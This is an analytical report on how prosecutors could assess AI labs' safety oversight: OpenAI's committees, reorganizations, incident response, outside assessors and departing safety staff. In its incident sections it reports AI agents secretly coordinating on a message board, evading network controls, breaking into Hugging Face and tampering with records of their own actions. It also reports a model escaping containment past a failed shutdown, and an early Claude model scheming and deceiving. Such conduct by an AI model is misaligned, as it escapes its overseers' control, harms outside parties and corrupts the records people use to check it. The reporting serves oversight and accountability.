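Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had caused other delays by requesting more data. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain quotes this testimony and notes that the dates and reasons are not public. The reasons matter because a committee shows more independence by delaying a launch against the chief executive's wishes than by agreeing to a delay management already wanted.

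The committee's membership also limits its independence. In September 2026 Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the corporation's board. The SSC is a committee of the nonprofit's board, so every other member must have been a director of the company whose releases they were reviewing.

OpenAI agreed to reduce this overlap within a year. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) requires at least two nonprofit directors, including Kolter, who do not serve on the corporation's board. The deadline was late October 2026. In September, Not For Private Gain reported that OpenAI had not yet named the second of these directors. The two directors who joined in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, sat on both boards and ran companies that were significant OpenAI customers.

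California's wording may be stricter than Delaware's. It calls for a "current" nonprofit director, besides Kolter, to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, OpenAI would have to take an existing director off the corporation's board to satisfy California, while recruiting an outsider would be enough for Delaware. Either way, Kolter and the second director would be a small minority of the nonprofit's board, though Kolter would have a colleague with no duty to the corporation.

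Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff, and its members work part-time. Under the California memorandum, the company must give the nonprofit the people and services it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides if they disagree. If the committee is short of staff, prosecutors should first find out whether it asked for any. A refusal would be evidence about the company, but if the committee never asked, that would suggest its directors weren't trying very hard to oversee the company.

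The nonprofit's board could also reduce the committee's authority. OpenAI must notify California before any material change, but the memorandum doesn't separately require the state's consent. California can take disputes over the memorandum to a court in San Francisco, and Delaware issued a subpoena in 2026. Breaking an undertaking isn't automatically a crime. But California relied on what OpenAI had told it when it agreed not to object, so a deliberate lie about who could stop a release would be much more serious than a missed deadline.

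OpenAI had not updated its Preparedness Framework to reflect any of this by September 2026. The April 2025 text still describes a single board that may reverse the chief executive's decisions and doesn't mention an approval right. OpenAI therefore had two public accounts of who had final authority, and a prosecutor would need internal records to learn which one staff followed.

### The teams OpenAI closed or merged

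OpenAI has reorganized its safety staff repeatedly. Three of the teams it closed were not checks on releases, although accounts of these changes often describe every closed team that way.

OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company disbanded in May 2024, did long-term research. The AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for more powerful AI, closed that October when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. The Mission Alignment team promoted the company's stated mission. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that the team's seven members had moved to other teams and that its leader, Joshua Achiam, would become "chief futurist".

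Executives may have heard fewer awkward questions as a result, but none of the three teams approved models for release. Their closest link to release decisions was in the December 2023 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which had the Preparedness team consult Superalignment and other groups on how to reduce the risks it found.

The July 2026 reorganization affected the reporting line more directly. OpenAI merged safety and research as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace him.

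When different executives run research and safety, a serious disagreement normally goes to the chief executive, and directors may hear about it. An executive who runs both can settle disagreements between the two teams privately. But that executive can also order researchers to wait for a safety test without negotiating with another department, and can't later claim that safety was somebody else's responsibility. Whether combining the two roles weakens the safety staff depends largely on how the executive's performance is judged.

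### Whether the Preparedness team still exists

The Preparedness team helped decide which models were safe to release. OpenAI's 2023 framework required it to evaluate and forecast serious risks and report regularly to the Safety Advisory Group. The team's leadership was not very stable. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that OpenAI had moved the team's founding head to another research job in 2024. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI hired from Anthropic in February 2026, led the team for about five months.

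The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological risk and cyber risk. Nobody appeared to have lost a job, and Scandinaro had moved to studying AI systems that improve themselves.

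OpenAI denied that it had disbanded its preparedness team and said the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Engadget understood that the only change was Scandinaro's departure as head of the team (*OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*, 2026). The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web added the denial to its own article. The Next Web admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

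In both accounts, Scandinaro no longer runs the team, and senior specialists each handle one kind of risk. The accounts differ on whether those specialists still form a team. OpenAI's statement doesn't cover whether anyone under Jain is responsible for preparedness as a whole, or whether Jain reports to the executive who runs both research and safety.

A prosecutor could settle much of this with ordinary company records. Personnel files would show who wrote the specialists' performance reviews before and after July. When a model was dangerous in two ways, the reports to the SAG would show whether one person still combined the findings or whether the SAG received separate reports from people who hadn't talked to each other.

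Even if the *Financial Times* is right, closing the team probably would not have violated OpenAI's current framework. The 2025 version assigns duties to the SAG, the chief executive and the "safety organization leader", but doesn't require a separate Preparedness team. So OpenAI could reorganize the people who do the testing without changing its published rules.

The Next Web observes that the timing looks bad, because the reported closure came shortly after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment. But OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model in August, so someone there could still hold back a model. The company had not said who made that decision.

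### Anthropic's officer and its trust

Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in May 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had crossed a danger threshold and whether the company could release it. If both had to agree, the officer had a veto. The officer also had to make sure the safety work had enough resources and promptly tell the board about serious breaches of the policy.

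Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took the post in October 2024. Prosecutors ask whether a head of compliance holds another job, and a chief science officer has an obvious interest in new models succeeding. But a cofounder is harder to ignore or dismiss than a specialist several levels down. Ellul and Yerramilli's bank study gives some reason to value that seniority, although it didn't examine risk officers who also ran the business they were supposed to restrain.

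The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a check from outside management. Its trustees own no Anthropic stock, and Anthropic designed the Trust to gain the power to elect a majority of the board. The trustees can't halt a model themselves. They would have to persuade the directors, or elect new ones when seats came up, which is too slow to stop a launch a week away. A large enough majority of stockholders can also change the Trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

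Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. In earlier versions, it committed to pausing training if its safeguards fell behind the danger of its models, but it could relax its requirements in some cases if another developer was moving forward without similar safeguards. Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause, arguing that pausing while others continued would let less careful developers take the lead. It promised instead to publish regular reports on its models' risks and a roadmap of safety goals.

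The change makes it harder to show that an executive overrode a safety rule. Under the earlier commitment, an evaluator could point to a missed requirement and argue that training had to stop. Executives now have more room for judgment, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove a judgment wrong. The risk reports partly offset this, because they contain specific claims that a prosecutor could compare with what the evaluators told management.

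### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework named the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Safety Compliance Council as examples of bodies that could approve the company's response to a dangerous capability in a model. A model with such a capability could go into general release only after the appropriate council had accepted a written argument that it was safe.

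On paper, this is a stronger power than OpenAI's SAG has, but the councils are part of management. Google DeepMind has named its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, as a co-chair of the Responsibility and Safety Council and its cofounder Shane Legg as leader of the AGI Safety Council. There appears to be no public record of a council refusing a release, and no public rule for what happens if Google's chief executive disagrees with a council.

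Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, leaves the decision to a leadership team that can approve a release, ask for more testing or require further safeguards. It doesn't name the team's members. Meta committed to stop developing a model that reached its "critical" risk level, but the framework doesn't specify who would give the order or whether an evaluator could appeal to the board.

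xAI wrote in August 2025 that it would make individual employees responsible for particular risks. It also said it might temporarily shut down a system if continuing to run it would make a catastrophe materially more likely. This gives each risk a clear owner, which is useful, but there is no public reporting line from those employees to the board of SpaceX, xAI's parent company. To find one, a prosecutor would probably need SpaceX's internal organization charts.

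### One central team or staff in every team

The Preparedness dispute raises the question of whether safety staff should form one team or work inside the teams that build the models. Regulators can question the leader of a central team, and that leader can take concerns to the board. But a central team can also become, in The Next Web's words, the place "where warnings go to be filed rather than acted on". Staff who work alongside the engineers can spot problems earlier and help fix them, but they may answer to a manager whose job is to ship the product.

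Both designs have failed elsewhere. TD Bank had a central anti-money-laundering department, but the department's own leaders enforced the flat budget. Boeing's certification staff worked inside the manufacturer, and many of them reported undue pressure. Where evaluators sit in the organization matters less than who sets their bonuses and whether they can safely take a disagreement to someone above their manager.

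The ECCP's questions about resources are easier to answer for a central safety team. It has its own budget, so prosecutors can see what it asked for and what managers refused. If safety work is part of each product team's budget, an evaluator may spend less time on it before a deadline without anyone having refused a request. Turnover is also easier to measure in a central team, because prosecutors can count its members from one year to the next.

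Dispersed staff have better access to information, since they already use the systems they need to test. They may also get more problems fixed. But an engineer who fixes a problem after an informal conversation leaves little evidence, so the company may later struggle to give prosecutors examples of concerns it acted on. A central team's formal reports would help the company's case if it had listened to the team, and hurt it otherwise.

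Of the five companies, OpenAI has published the most detailed arrangements for access to the board. Its arrangements are weaker on independence from management, because its chief executive chooses the SAG's members and all but one of the directors overseeing the corporation also sat on its board in September 2026. Anthropic's arrangement is strong on seniority but weak on the question about second jobs. Public documents show that Google DeepMind has a formal approval step, but they don't show that the people who carry it out have much independence. Meta and xAI have published too little for an outsider to answer most of these questions, but that isn't evidence that their internal arrangements are bad.

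OpenAI also has a chief compliance officer, whom the California Attorney General's memorandum mentions as someone who trains directors. The company could direct prosecutors' questions about the compliance function to that officer and argue that the SAG is not part of that function. Prosecutors would then want to know whether the compliance officer ever saw the SAG's reports. If not, the people responsible for preventing crimes at OpenAI may not have known what its evaluators had found.

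## What incident records and outside assessors show

Formal powers matter to prosecutors mainly if people use them when something goes wrong. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could exploit security flaws, using an exam called ExploitGym, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI later published a fairly detailed account of what its staff had noticed beforehand.

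### The warnings before the breach

The first known warning came in late May, about six weeks before the break-in. According to OpenAI's August 26 technical report, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents left notes for one another, and also saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. OpenAI doesn't say which team this was or whether the team told anyone.

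On June 27 a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research systems. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

The agents continued for another week, until their activity took a shared software service offline. Responders then discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI shut it down on July 5, closed the security holes it had found, and resumed its cyber tests on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders of incident response still didn't know about the message board, although responders had identified it eight days before the shutdown.

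The agents were back on the internet by July 8 and broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. After a new alert on July 19, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, and it said so publicly on July 21.

The people at OpenAI who saw the warning signs apparently didn't object to the run, and nothing in this account shows a manager overruling control staff, as executives did at HSBC. OpenAI says the agents' behavior didn't fit neatly into either its safety or its security categories, and that recognizing it could take several specialist teams. So the researchers best able to see why secret cooperation between agents was alarming may never have heard about it. A prosecutor would also want to know whom the on-call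 staff "advised", since someone else may have made the final decision.

OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Prosecutors made a similar calculation about TD Bank when they counted the alerts that a discarded rule would have produced. Monitoring of written reasoning existed before July, but OpenAI hadn't applied it to every training and test run in which models used tools.

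At TD Bank, however, staff proposed better monitoring and executives rejected it, partly because of cost. No public document shows that anyone at OpenAI asked for wider monitoring before July and was refused. If such a request exists, it would probably be more useful to prosecutors than anything OpenAI has published about the breach.

The knowledge of the May team and the June responders generally counts as the company's. They knew that agents were communicating and getting around controls, but that doesn't mean they knew the agents would attack another company. Federal hacking offences generally require someone to act knowingly or intentionally, and there is no public sign that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents to break into Hugging Face.

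OpenAI wrote in a blog post that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response, but in the technical report it wrote that they "could have". OpenAI's lawyers would presumably prefer the second version, because the first comes closer to admitting that staff made the wrong decision. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company earlier that week.

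### What OpenAI changed afterwards

Prosecutors ask how a company responded to a failure as well as whether its controls failed, because the response can be better evidence of how the company is run. Some of the flaws the agents exploited were previously unknown, and even a careful company can miss those. How staff respond to a warning depends more on things the company controls, such as their instructions and whether they expect to get in trouble for stopping an expensive run. Prosecutors also need to know whether the company found the root cause, since a company that fixes only the exploited flaw may soon have another incident.

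OpenAI did roughly that in early July, when it fixed the software and restarted the tests. It has gone further since the breach and is writing rules on which kinds of behavior staff must escalate and which teams must take part in the response. It also promised to "clarify decision rights" over stopping an activity, isolating systems and approving a restart, which suggests it may have been unclear in June who could stop the run.

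Staff who receive the most serious alerts can now end an experiment themselves. OpenAI is also working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody answers the alert. The company says its Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee took part in reviewing the repairs, but it doesn't say whether either body asked for changes.

On September 20, soon after the repairs, an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment and a mechanism for shutting it down failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Within a week OpenAI had paused training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* calls it the second pause in three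 months and quotes OpenAI saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

A prosecutor could argue that the controls failed again after OpenAI had promised stronger ones. The company could answer that it stopped training within days this time, whereas in June it let the agents continue. Both points are probably right. To judge whether the new escalation rules worked, a prosecutor would need to know who learned of the September escape and how quickly.

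### Who decided to slow down in August

OpenAI had also slowed its work that summer. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements.

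On August 18 OpenAI disclosed the two-week training pause and the hold on its largest planned run. The pause had begun by July 30, when Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed the Critical rating, said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release.

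OpenAI's announcements attribute all of these decisions to "we". Altman explained them in public, and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, briefed reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Formally, the chief executive decides after hearing from the SAG, but there is no public record of what the SAG recommended about Astra, or when. During the same period, OpenAI and the *Financial Times* disagreed over whether the Preparedness team still existed.

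Some evidence suggests that safety staff had real influence. OpenAI gave up time on its most valuable models and put safety and alignment work first in line to move into the new secure systems. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes a shift of resources toward safety. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said the slowdown broadly fits the company's framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. If so, OpenAI followed a written rule despite the lost time.

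The speed of the Astra decision may be better evidence than the pause itself. OpenAI said it reached a conclusion the night before the announcement, based on expert assessments and evaluations over "the past few days". Decision-makers therefore seem to have learned of the evaluators' bad news within days. In June and July, the leaders in charge of incident response did not learn of the message board for more than a week.

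But OpenAI had other reasons to slow down. Its agents had just attacked another company, and it was preparing to sell shares. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if needed. Fortune (2026) reports that some in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. Pachocki had signed it, and Altman said in July that AI companies might have to pace development. A safety team doesn't need the power to overrule anyone when the chief executive and the chief scientist both favor slowing down.

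A made-up example shows why the timing of a pause matters. Suppose 90% of companies with powerful safety teams would pause after a public breach, and so would 70% of those with weak ones. A pause would then do little to distinguish the two. If nobody outside the company knew about the problem and the figures were 90% and 20%, a pause would be strong evidence of a powerful safety team. OpenAI's slowdown was closer to the first case, although the Astra rating came from internal tests that the public would not otherwise have known about.

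A prosecutor could compare the SAG's recommendations with what executives did. If the SAG asked for a two-week pause before executives had shown any interest in one, that would be good evidence of its influence. The pause would be weaker evidence if the SAG had asked for two months. The same comparison is worth making for the August 28 restart, because someone had to decide that the new safeguards were good enough.

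### Decisions at other companies

Anthropic at first took a different position from OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in mid-August Anthropic said a pause on its most capable models would not be required if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. By early September Anthropic had paused training too, Fortune reported. A prosecutor would want to know whether new facts had led the company to change its position or whether safety staff had disagreed with the first statement.

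In 2025, Anthropic let Apollo Research, an outside testing group, examine an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo advised against deploying that version, even internally, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic trained the model further before releasing it that May, and published Apollo's advice in the model's documentation. This shows that an outside warning reached the people preparing the release, but not what would have happened if the problem had been expensive to fix.

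In January 2026 Reuters reported on internal Meta documents that New Mexico had filed in a lawsuit. According to the filing, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg approved minors' access to AI companions after safety staff had warned that the chatbots could engage in sexual conversations. Meta accused the state of picking documents selectively. Unlike the OpenAI record, the filing, if accurate, identifies a specific warning and a named executive who went ahead despite it.

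There seems to be no comparable public record for Google DeepMind or xAI. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, about three weeks before publishing a safety document for it. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its safety document the following month. Critics saw both delays as signs of haste, but a late document doesn't prove that the tests were late, and no one has shown that safety staff at either company objected.

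Single decisions like these are hard to interpret without knowing what staff decided in other cases. On-call staff at a large company deal with many alerts, and most of the time they are presumably right to let work continue. The June 27 decision would look like an isolated mistake if OpenAI's staff had stopped most earlier runs in which agents got around their controls, but more like company practice if they had never stopped one. Prosecutors can subpoena the company's logs to check, while outsiders see only the cases that ended badly or that a company chose to publicize.

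Older cases are of limited help. In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of its GPT-4o model into about a week before the May launch and had planned the launch party before knowing the results. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The episode suggests that evaluators were under pressure before 2026. But it is weak evidence about how OpenAI works now, because the company has since rewritten its framework and replaced much of its safety leadership.

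### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigated the agents' behavior. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited them back twice, the second time to supply data they had said was missing. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and analyzed about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

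OpenAI set the period the investigators could cover, June 26 to July 13, which included the June 27 alert. But the agreement covered only how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, not why staff let the run continue. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, Redwood, 2026) lists the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs among the excluded subjects. The investigators also didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to confirm its claims. OpenAI is therefore still the only source on what staff knew and decided before the breach.

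OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of the terms. METR stated that the company had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except in the places METR marked.

Critics said the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow. Some argued that the report shouldn't be called independent, because OpenAI could redact it and decide whether to invite the same people back. They also objected that the investigators had relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the records, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. METR acknowledged that it couldn't rule out having been misled by the model.

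METR also acknowledged that it needs good relationships with AI companies and that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in again. It wrote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. A company that cites the report in its defence would have to address that admission. Still, the report contains plenty that is unflattering to OpenAI's models, including their efforts to tamper with records of their own actions. OpenAI's decision to let METR publish this is some evidence of openness, but it reveals little about whether OpenAI's own safety staff can challenge management. Before the report came out, METR had called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder.

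### Assessors who stay longer

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

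OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR is only partly comparable to a bank examiner. Examiners work for the government, and a bank can't legally refuse them its records or make them leave, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. Even government examiners may not be enough to get problems fixed. TD Bank left weaknesses in place for years after its regulator reported them, though those reports later helped prosecutors show what the bank had known.

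If METR were working inside an AI company and told executives in writing that evaluators lacked time to finish a test, and the executives released the model anyway, prosecutors would have a dated warning from an assessor who doesn't depend on the company for a salary. To write such a warning, METR would need to see the test schedules and any requests for staff or compute that managers had refused, as well as the models. It would also need to talk to evaluators without their managers present. Evaluators may be reluctant to talk, particularly since one researcher has already lost a job over contact with METR.

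The presence of assessors is weaker evidence. A company might welcome them because its safety team is strong and it has little to hide, but it might also bring them in to make up for a weak team or to improve its image. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have not announced comparable arrangements, as far as the public record shows.

### Scorecards

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, gives companies letter grades in its AI Safety Index. For the July 2025 edition, it collected evidence on 33 indicators from public documents and a questionnaire, and a panel of outside experts assigned the grades. On governance and accountability, Anthropic got an A−, OpenAI and xAI a C−, Google DeepMind a D and Meta a D−. In the December 2025 edition, no company scored above a C+ overall.

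These grades predate the Hugging Face breach and don't measure what went wrong there. The governance category includes a company's legal structure and whistleblowing policy. Experts can judge from public documents how well these are designed, but not whether an on-call employee would feel able to stop a test on a Saturday, when the June 27 alert arrived. The grades also reward disclosure, so a company that keeps good internal practices private may score badly.

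A prosecutor could still use the evidence behind the grades. Usual industry practice matters under the Sentencing Guidelines, and the index shows side by side what several AI companies say they do. For example, if four of them had published a policy on how staff can raise safety concerns, a fifth would find it harder to argue that nobody in the industry did so.

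## Who left, how many, and what they said

Prosecutors who follow the ECCP ask about the turnover rate among a company's control staff. Very few turnover rates for AI safety teams are public, but many of the people who left are known by name, because senior people who leave these companies often say publicly why they left.

The table lists ten of the best-known departures between April 2024 and October 2026. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people.

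| Date | Who left, and what job | Stated reason | Next job |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo, governance researcher, OpenAI | Lost confidence that OpenAI would handle AGI responsibly | Founded a nonprofit that forecasts AI |
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist and co-head of Superalignment, OpenAI | None, and he praised the company | Founded Safe Superintelligence |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, head of alignment and co-head of Superalignment, OpenAI | Disagreed with leaders over priorities; too little compute | Anthropic |
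| August 2024 | John Schulman, cofounder, OpenAI | Wanted to concentrate on alignment and hands-on research | Anthropic |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage, senior adviser for AGI readiness, OpenAI | Wanted independence and freedom to publish | Nonprofit policy work, then founded the auditing group AVERI |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, head of a safeguards research team, Anthropic | General peril to the world; difficulty of living by one's values | Said he might study poetry |
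| July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke, head of safety, OpenAI | None known | Not known |
| July 2026 | Joshua Achiam, chief futurist, OpenAI | None known | Not known |
| August 2026 | Chloé Bakalar, head of ethics, OpenAI | None known | Not known |
| October 2026 | David Robinson, head of transparency work on the safety team, OpenAI | Launches too fast, too little care | Not known |

### What jobs they held

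A prosecutor would first check which of these people were control staff. Robinson's job was probably the closest to compliance work. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) says he led the safety team's transparency work. He helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for twelve frontier model launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). In those reports, OpenAI tells the public what it tested before a release. If prosecutors suspected one of the reports was false, they would want to talk to Robinson early.

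Heidecke's job was also close to a control function, but it isn't clear how voluntary his departure was. OpenAI was merging safety with research at the time. It made Mia Glaese vice president of research and safety and said she would build safety work more deeply into the research teams. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, thanked Heidecke for his contributions but gave no reason for the departure. Heidecke may have resigned over the change, or the change may have eliminated his job.

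Achiam left OpenAI in July, five months after news that he would become its chief futurist. Bakalar left in August, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* called her the latest in a string of departing safety leaders. A futurist or an ethicist may have real influence but would not normally test models or be able to delay a release. Sutskever, Leike and Sharma led research, while Brundage and Kokotajlo worked on policy and governance. So at most two of the ten people held jobs that a prosecutor could easily compare with a compliance officer's.

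Jacob Coxon isn't in the table because he did not work in safety. His resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 got as much attention as most of the others, after he wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that he had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In an account of *New York Magazine*'s interviews with eight people who left AI companies, the Chinese business site Huxiu calls him a capabilities researcher, someone who works to make models more powerful. He had been at Anthropic for four months when he resigned.

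Coxon could still be a useful witness. He told the magazine that he decided to leave after discussing the company's plans for the next year with its head of research. By his account, some of the people in those discussions no longer expected government regulation to arrive in time. His account is evidence of what senior staff believed, but his departure doesn't belong in a count of departing safety staff.

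### Departures from the other companies

Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, left Google in May 2023 in the company's best-known departure. He was not on a safety team either. He said he left so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and added that Google had acted very responsibly.

CNN reported in January 2026 that three people who worked on safety at xAI, including the head of product safety, had announced their departures within a few weeks. They gave no reasons. The announcements came shortly before a scandal over xAI's Grok chatbot, which was producing sexualized images of real people at users' request. xAI's safety team was small, so losing three people might have mattered more there than at OpenAI. A prosecutor would want to know whether any of the three had asked for a filter that could have blocked the images.

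Departures from the safety teams at Google DeepMind and Meta have had less publicity, but that is weak evidence that fewer people left. Both teams are part of much larger companies, where a dissatisfied researcher can often transfer to another job, and transfers seldom make the news.

### Which reasons matter under the ECCP

When people say they left because the team had too few resources, or because managers overruled it or ignored its concerns, their reasons bear directly on the ECCP's questions. A researcher who leaves out of fear of the technology, or for a more interesting job, may be sincere without revealing anything about how the company treated its control staff.

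Leike gave both relevant reasons, and Kokotajlo gave the second. According to Huxiu, Kokotajlo told *New York Magazine* that OpenAI's leaders were very good at listening to everyone, saying they agreed, and then doing nothing. This would be damaging evidence if he could name the concern, the executive and the date. Without those details, an executive can reply that listening to an argument and rejecting it is part of the job.

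Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reported that safety researchers had left OpenAI and Anthropic in the same week that February. Sharma gave mostly general reasons for leaving. His letter warned that the "world is in peril" from AI, bioweapons and other crises, words that Arrowsmith Press' *The Sky Did Not Burn* quotes without naming him. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and at Anthropic, how hard it is to let values govern actions. This hints at some conflict inside the company, but he did not describe a decision or a refused request.

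Less than three months after Leike complained about compute, Schulman wrote explicitly that he was not leaving OpenAI for lack of support for alignment research, and that its leaders had been very committed to investing in it. The two may have been describing different teams or different months, and Schulman may have wanted to leave on good terms. In any case, a defence lawyer would use his statement as evidence that OpenAI supported alignment research.

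Brundage's reasons are harder to classify. He wanted more freedom to publish and said OpenAI's limits had become too much for him, though he thought some of them were reasonable. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, but he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find that controversial.

Sutskever gave no reason for leaving. In his farewell post he expressed confidence that the company's AGI would be "both safe and beneficial", as quoted in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). He had voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive six months earlier, so he may have had more to say. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time also discouraged criticism, so a polite farewell from that period is weak evidence that the person was content.

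### What Leike and Robinson said

Leike left within days of Sutskever in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that he had for quite some time disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities, Goldman and Kahn report. He also said his team had sometimes struggled to get compute, and that its research was getting harder to do.

The remark about compute is the most useful to a prosecutor because company records can confirm or refute it. They would show what the team asked for and received each quarter. Other people also later gave journalists figures for the 20% pledge. The sentence about shiny products, which headlines quoted, is an opinion about the whole company. Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. He conceded very little by saying so, since almost any company could say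 the same about safety.

*OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024), published a week after the resignations, drew a conclusion about the whole company. But Leike's complaint is evidence only about his own research team. A prosecutor would need other witnesses to learn whether the evaluators who tested products had the same trouble.

Robinson published his essay in *The Atlantic* on October 3, 2026, after three and a half years at OpenAI. He argued that the company's practice of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems emerge had become too dangerous. According to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), he wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake couldn't cause a disaster.

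*OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, an article on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), summarizes the essay's more specific claims. Robinson wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying safely, keeping reactors from melting down, or helping a financial system grow without collapsing. Under the ECCP, prosecutors ask whether control staff have the right experience and qualifications. OpenAI could check Robinson's claim against its staff's résumés. It could also argue that aviation experience matters less than knowledge of AI models, which hardly anyone outside the industry has.

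He also wrote that staff were so busy sprinting from launch to launch that they rarely had time to consider major changes. Time is a resource, though it seldom appears in a budget. A prosecutor could check his complaint against the launch calendar and the dates when evaluators received each model.

He was even more specific about a security failure that came after the Hugging Face breach and was apparently the escape of a research model in September. He said a monitoring system raised an alert but did not shut the model down, and someone stopped the training run by hand two and a half hours later. If OpenAI's 30-minute rule for critical security alerts applied to this alert, staff took about five times as long as the rule allowed.

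OpenAI did not answer Robinson point by point. A spokesperson said that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", The Express Tribune reports. The company also said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring, according to Constantin.

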